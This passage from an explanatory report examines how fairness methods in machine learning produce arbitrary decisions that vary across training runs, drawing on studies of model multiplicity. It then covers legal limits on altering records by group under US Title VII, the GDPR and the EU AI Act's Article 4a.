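| Data set | Decisions that differ in an average run | Decisions that differ in all ten runs |
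|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Bank | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| COMPAS | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Credit | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Dutch census | 25.8% | 4.6% |

On COMPAS, only about one in eight of the people affected in a typical run were affected in every run. Some of this variation would occur without any fairness method, because retraining a neural network from a new random start also changes some predictions.

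The methods also differ in whom they help. On Adult, LFR predicted a high income for about 17% of people, while a method that adjusts uncertain decisions after training did so for about 9%, with similar accuracy and fairness scores. At least 15% of LFR's changes worked against parity, for example by changing a woman's prediction from high to low income. Among men, LFR more often changed decisions about those born outside the United States and those with high capital gains. But these patterns disappeared when the researchers retrained the models, so they are not a stable feature of the method.

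Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) show in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that fairness requirements can themselves increase such disagreement. They trained models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed that sets the starting point of training. The original models mostly agreed. After a fairness correction, predictions stayed consistent for about half the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. None of the corrections they name is a pre-processing method, so the result may not apply to altered training data.

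In one of their examples, a stricter requirement can leave more choices open. Suppose the most accurate rule uses a cut-off of 0 but violates the limit on group differences. The best permitted cut-offs may then be one below 0 and one above, equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone whose score falls between them gets a different decision depending on which cut-off the developer picks.

They also prove that equal accuracy across groups does not prevent extreme disagreement between models. If 20 models are each allowed to misclassify 5% of people, each can make its errors on a different 5%. All 20 then have the same accuracy in both groups, yet everyone gets a wrong decision from one of them.

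Their remedy is to average the scores of many models, which reduced disagreement in their tests while preserving accuracy and group fairness. But averaging would not work for the lender's lottery. If the lender averaged many random versions of each applicant's record and then applied a 50% cut-off, it would approve every strong applicant in A (average 5/6) and refuse every weak applicant in B (average 1/6). The 20-point gap would return because the randomness had closed it.

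Agreement between models is not enough to protect individuals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) pools models from ten random seeds with comparable accuracy and differences in error rates. If r of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. With ten models, 25 pairs disagree if five models are wrong, and none disagree if all ten are wrong. Agreement can therefore increase because the models are all wrong about the same people.

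Group results also vary between training runs. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research in which randomness in training caused large differences in group fairness. It also cites a study in which the same model got very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices, so a developer could choose a flattering score.

### Legal limits on altering records by group

In US employment law, the strictest limit concerns test scores. Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which Congress added in 1991, prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which public employment agencies reported applicants' ranks within their own racial group.

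Repair by rank does much the same thing. In the SAT example of Feldman and colleagues, a man and a woman who both scored 500 end up with 625 and 437.5. An employer that did this to applicants' scores on a hiring test would be doing what the section prohibits, even if it aimed to reduce discrimination. The prohibition applies less directly to training a model on altered past scores and then judging applicants on their real ones, since no applicant's own score changes. An employer that did this could still face a claim of disparate treatment. The section covers employment tests, so it does not determine what a lender may do, and it is less clear how it applies to other recorded features, such as years of experience.

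Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate, and organisations must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". A bank that overwrites a customer's income with an invented figure would struggle to meet that requirement. A separate copy, clearly marked as altered and used only for training, is easier to defend because its purpose is different. That defence is much weaker if the bank later relies on the altered record to make a decision about the customer. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous data, which is one attraction of synthetic records, provided nobody can trace them back to real people.

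Most methods also need to know each person's group. Ethnic origin, religion and health are among the "special categories" of data that EU law protects more strictly, while sex and age are not. A new Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits the use of special categories to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, providers of high-risk systems must meet these conditions:

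- The processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the aim.
- Technical measures restrict further use of the data, and security is state of the art.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

Another law firm, DLA Piper, says that meeting only some of the safeguards is not enough. The article also extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

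The deletion rule fits a one-time correction of training data better than a pipeline that needs every new applicant's ethnicity. A lender using the mapping of Calmon and colleagues would have to keep collecting that information for as long as it used the model. The group-blind method of Zhou and Mareček avoids this by using only the distribution of features in each group, but it may have to change many more records. Even if a lender meets Article 4a's conditions for processing sensitive data, it must still show that treating applicants differently by group is lawful under anti-discrimination law.
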